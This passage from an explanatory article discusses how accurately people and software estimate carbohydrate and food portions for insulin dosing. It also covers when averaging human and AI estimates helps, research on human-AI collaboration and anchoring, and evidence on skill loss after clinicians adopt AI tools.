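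The ratio can be wrong too. Two common rules of thumb divide 450 or 500 by the person's total daily insulin. In *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, a 2026 study of adults who learned carbohydrate counting from dietitians, patients' individual ratios differed substantially from the ones these rules gave. The study doesn't establish which method is better, but the choice can change the dose considerably. If a woman takes 40 units a day and her individual ratio is 8 g per unit, the rules would give her 11.25 or 12.5 g instead. For a 60 g meal, she would take 7.5 units by her own ratio and 5.3 or 4.8 by the rules. A 15 g error in the carbohydrate estimate would change her dose by less, about 1.9 units.

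Specialists often miss the 10 g limit, as the Bern dietitians did with about two-thirds of their estimates.

### What patients get wrong, and what a pump can absorb

Patients usually count carbohydrates themselves. Brazeau, Mircescu and colleagues (2013), in *Carbohydrate counting accuracy and blood glucose variability in adults*, followed 50 adults with type 1 diabetes for three days. The patients' estimates differed from a dietitian's calculation by an average of 15.4 g per meal, and they underestimated 63% of the 448 meals. The dietitian worked from the patients' own food records, so any food they forgot to record would be missing from both figures, and the true errors may have been larger. Patients with larger errors had more variable glucose, but the errors accounted for only about 11% of the differences in variability between patients.

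*Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals*, a study of the GoCARB app, found larger errors. Its 19 participants with type 1 diabetes were off by 27.9 g on average, compared with 12.3 g for the app. A few very large errors, some as high as 200 g, raised the participants' average. Still, 41% of their estimates were off by 20 g or more, and an overestimate of that size caused hypoglycaemia in the breakfast experiment.

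Most of these patients' errors were underestimates, which lead to high glucose rather than low. Small meals may be an exception. The researchers who simulated safe limits cite studies in which people tended to underestimate large meals and overestimate snacks, as compression would predict. A patient who overestimates a snack takes too much insulin, which can cause low glucose.

Automated insulin delivery can correct some of these errors. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Most systems are "hybrid", so the user still enters the carbohydrate before a meal. If the entry was too low, the pump adds insulin over the next few hours. If it was too high, the pump can cut its background supply, but it can't take back insulin it has already delivered.

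*Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* tested whether people using hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps need to count carbohydrate at all. In random order, 46 people aged 12 to 20 spent three months counting carbohydrate and three months choosing from meal sizes set for them individually. Their glucose was in range 70.7% of the time with counting and 69.9% with the preset sizes. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 5 percentage points, and the data ruled out a loss of more than about 2.4.

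Counting made more difference with another system, the MiniMed 780G. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, adolescents who chose between three fixed amounts were in range 73.5% of the time, and those who counted were in range 80.3% of the time, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* reports nearly the same gap after 12 months, but also that even the group with fixed amounts met the recommended target.

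Suppose a teenager's three preset amounts are 30, 60 and 90 g. Even if he always picks the nearest, he can be off by 15 g on an ordinary meal, and the SMASH result suggests that a good pump can handle such errors. The pump still needs a rough estimate of how much he is eating. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* reports that systems that are not told about a meal have consistently left glucose too high afterwards. People who inject their insulin have no software to correct their errors, so the 10 g limit matters most for them.

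### When two estimates are better than one

If one estimate isn't accurate enough, a clinic can have two people judge the same meal, or a person and a program, and take the average. The gain depends on whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. If two estimators have the same scatter and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

scatter of the average = scatter × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

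The table applies this to estimators who each have a scatter of 15 g. The last column extends the formula to ten of them.

| Correlation between errors | Average of two (g) | Average of ten (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

When estimators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten estimates is little better than using one. For the same reason, asking the same language model again helps only with its run-to-run variation.

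Averaging two estimates doesn't remove a bias they share. If a dietitian puts a 100 g meal at 85 g and the software puts it at 81 g, their average is 83 g. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports that the software underestimated carbohydrate in high-carbohydrate meals and overestimated it in low-carbohydrate ones. People often make the same mistake, so the average of a dietitian's and a program's estimates will probably be too low for a very large dinner.

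A plain average can also be worse than the better estimator alone. If the dietitian's scatter is 15 g, a colleague's is 25 g, and their errors correlate at 0.3, the average has a scatter of 16.4 g, which is worse than the dietitian's own. In this example, averaging helps only if the colleague's scatter is below about 22 g. Giving more weight to the better estimator avoids the loss, but even the best weights would only reduce the scatter to 14.3 g.

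To decide whether to average a dietitian's estimates with the software's, a clinic would need to weigh a set of meals and record the error each made on every meal. Their average errors alone wouldn't show whether they make errors on the same meals.

Yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, can't be averaged in this way. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out when a person and a program together can be more accurate than either alone. For example, if a doctor is right on 80 of 100 scans, a program on 85, and both on the same 70, they disagree on 25 scans, and the program is right on 15 of those. The doctor could match the program by always deferring to it. To do better, she has to settle more than 15 of the disagreements correctly, which requires some sign of who is wrong in each case. For quantities, though,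 the average of two estimates can be more accurate than both, even when nobody knows which is closer.

### Experts who rate the parts and a formula that combines them

Researchers can ask experts to rate the parts of a problem, then combine the ratings with a formula instead of asking the experts for a final answer. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn tested this in a study published in 1972. Three pathologists, one of them an internationally known authority, examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was usually fatal at the time. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived.

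The pathologists rated nine features of each slide that they considered important, then gave an overall rating of disease severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival. Einhorn used the first 100 patients to find the combination of the nine ratings that best predicted survival, and tested that formula on the other 93. The formula predicted their survival modestly, but clearly better than the overall ratings did.

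The pathologists could evidently see features that mattered, but they didn't weigh them in a way that predicted survival. The comparison was uneven, because the formula was fitted to 100 known outcomes and the pathologists may never have had such systematic feedback. They were also rating severity, not predicting how long a patient would live. Still, a hospital could fit a formula to known outcomes far more easily than it could retrain its pathologists.

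Einhorn's study belongs to a line of research that the American psychologist Paul Meehl began in 1954, when he reviewed about twenty comparisons of predictions by clinicians and by statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl also gave an example of when a person should overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Campagner and colleagues describe such "broken leg" cases as relatively uncommon. Later researchers in Meehl's tradition worried that clinicians think they see these cases too often, and so overrule good formulas too often.

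Food suits this arrangement well because the formula is already known and needs no fitting. A dietitian can judge the volume of each food, and a program can multiply by density and composition and add up the results. The trained hospital staff in Arkansas worked this way when they entered the percentage eaten of each item and a computer calculated the calories. The dietitian can also notice facts that the program lacks and that change the sum, such as a patient's habit of cooking rice in coconut milk or the sugar in a clear glaze.

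### Correcting the software's number

People who use a photo app usually see its estimate first and then correct it. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of correcting it. In MyFitnessPal, 30 people searched a database for the right food and edited the amounts by hand. In a new app, they told the software in speech or text what was wrong, or picked from its suggestions, and it rebuilt the record for them to check.

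The new method took about 50 seconds a meal instead of 64 and needed half as many clicks, and 27 of the 30 people preferred it. Its average energy error was also smaller, at 72 kcal instead of 103. The average carbohydrate error was almost the same, at 11.7 g and 11.9 g, so a patient setting an insulin dose would have gained only convenience. The participants nevertheless trusted the new app's records more and were more confident in them.

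The study had weaknesses. Everyone used the manual method first, so practice may have improved their results with the second method. The two apps also ran on different estimating software, and the reference values came from people's own reports of what they had eaten. The main weakness was that participants were given a card listing what each meal contained, so they didn't have to notice the mistakes themselves.

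Noticing may be the harder part, because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen. The people who judged 296 chocolate candies gave very different answers depending on the count they started from. Likewise, cardiologists in the Cedars-Sinai heart trial usually stayed within 5 points of the first reading on their screen, although their final figures differed by more than that, on average, from earlier readings of the same exams. Working from the same traced video may also have kept them close to the first reading.

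Wrong suggestions also mislead doctors making a diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which the AI's mistakes misled even physicians with training in AI. But doctors may also ignore good advice. In another trial in the review, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

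People with long experience of their own meals can also be reluctant to accept an app's estimates. Piazza, Laesser and colleagues (2025), in *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, randomly assigned 44 adults with automated insulin pumps to use the photo app SNAQ for three weeks or to continue as usual. The SNAQ users followed the app's carbohydrate figure only 19% of the time, and many of their entries differed from it by more than 20 g.

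Their glucose still improved. After adjustment for each group's starting level, the SNAQ users spent 6.6 percentage points more of the day in range than the comparison group. The result didn't vary significantly with how far people departed from the app's figure, so the benefit probably didn't come from the figure itself. Piazza and colleagues suggest that photographing a meal made people pay more attention to it and to their insulin. Part of the gap arose because the comparison group got worse by 2.4 points, and everyone knew which group they were in.

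*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

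*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that a person and an AI working together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People seem to get useful help from a weaker program, but to worsen the results of a stronger one by overruling it when it is right.

In October 2026 the same team repeated the analysis with newer studies of generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, combinations did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so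 some of the data may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies and was not automated.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. It fits the evidence on food, where the software can supply values from food tables and do the arithmetic while the person adds details the photograph doesn't show.

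When a dietitian and the software judge the same quantity, the dietitian should write down her estimate before she sees the software's. If she sees the software's estimate of 45 g first and moves her own halfway towards it, averaging the two then gives the software three-quarters of the weight. Her error will also correlate more closely with the software's, so averaging will remove less of it. Sánchez proposes, as an untested idea, that doctors similarly form their own view of a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

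### Whether the skill fades

A dietitian who accepts the software's estimate every day may lose the ability to estimate portions herself. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study of what happened after four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The study looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software.

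Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Differences between the patient groups could explain some of the decline, because the later group differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may have remained. They didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly.

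A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no such loss. Researchers installed the software in half of a hospital's examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients between 2021 and 2023. Detection did not decline in the rooms without the software, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept a high detection rate. The study covered a single hospital, and neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software.

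Both studies are about detection, not estimation. A doctor who relies on the software to mark growths may stop searching the whole screen. A dietitian looking at a plate of rice has nothing to search for, but she might lose her sense of what 100 g looks like. The British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026) warns of skill loss in heart ultrasound, where readers estimate a quantity, but it gives reasons for concern rather than measurements.

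Piazza and colleagues had both groups judge the carbohydrate in 16 meal pictures before and after the three weeks, and neither group's accuracy changed significantly. Three weeks is too short to rule out a gradual loss of accuracy, especially since these users mostly kept making their own estimates.

Some skill would fade even if people never used software. Staff who took the online course on blood loss had lost most of the benefit nine months later. A dietitian who never sees food weighed may also have less skill to lose than a colonoscopist, because nothing in her daily work has kept her estimates accurate.

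### Software as a teacher

Software might instead give dietitians the feedback that their practice lacks. An app could ask for the dietitian's estimate before showing its own. There is a little evidence that apps help people learn. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, a 2026 review, reports that users of the iSpy app made smaller carbohydrate errors at follow-up than people receiving usual care, and fewer errors above 10 g. This would show learning only if they took the test without the app. The SNAQ users, who saw the app's figures for three weeks, got no better at judging pictures.

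An app's figure is also only an estimate. Random errors would do limited harm, because they mostly cancel out over many plates. If the software's figures for rice have a scatter of 40 g and no bias, the average error over 20 mounds would typically be about 9 g, and she could still learn the right scale. Compression would do more harm, because it wouldn't cancel out. Software that is correct at 200 g and has an exponent of 0.75 would estimate a 400 g plate at about 336 g, and she would learn to underestimate large meals because she was relying on a source that looked authoritative.

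A program can avoid this by using photographs of weighed food, such as the dishes in Nutrition5k. It would show a dish, ask for an estimate in grams and a 50% range, and then give the true weight. It could choose portions from very small to very large, so that she learns the slope as well as the scale, and withhold some answers so that she doesn't come to depend on them. It would also record how often her ranges contained the true weight, which few dietitians can currently find out.

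The photographs would need an object of known size beside the food. Practice on a screen may not carry over to a real plate, so she should still weigh a few meals in a kitchen. A trial could test the method by assigning dietitians to this practice or their usual work, and having both groups judge freshly weighed meals six months later.
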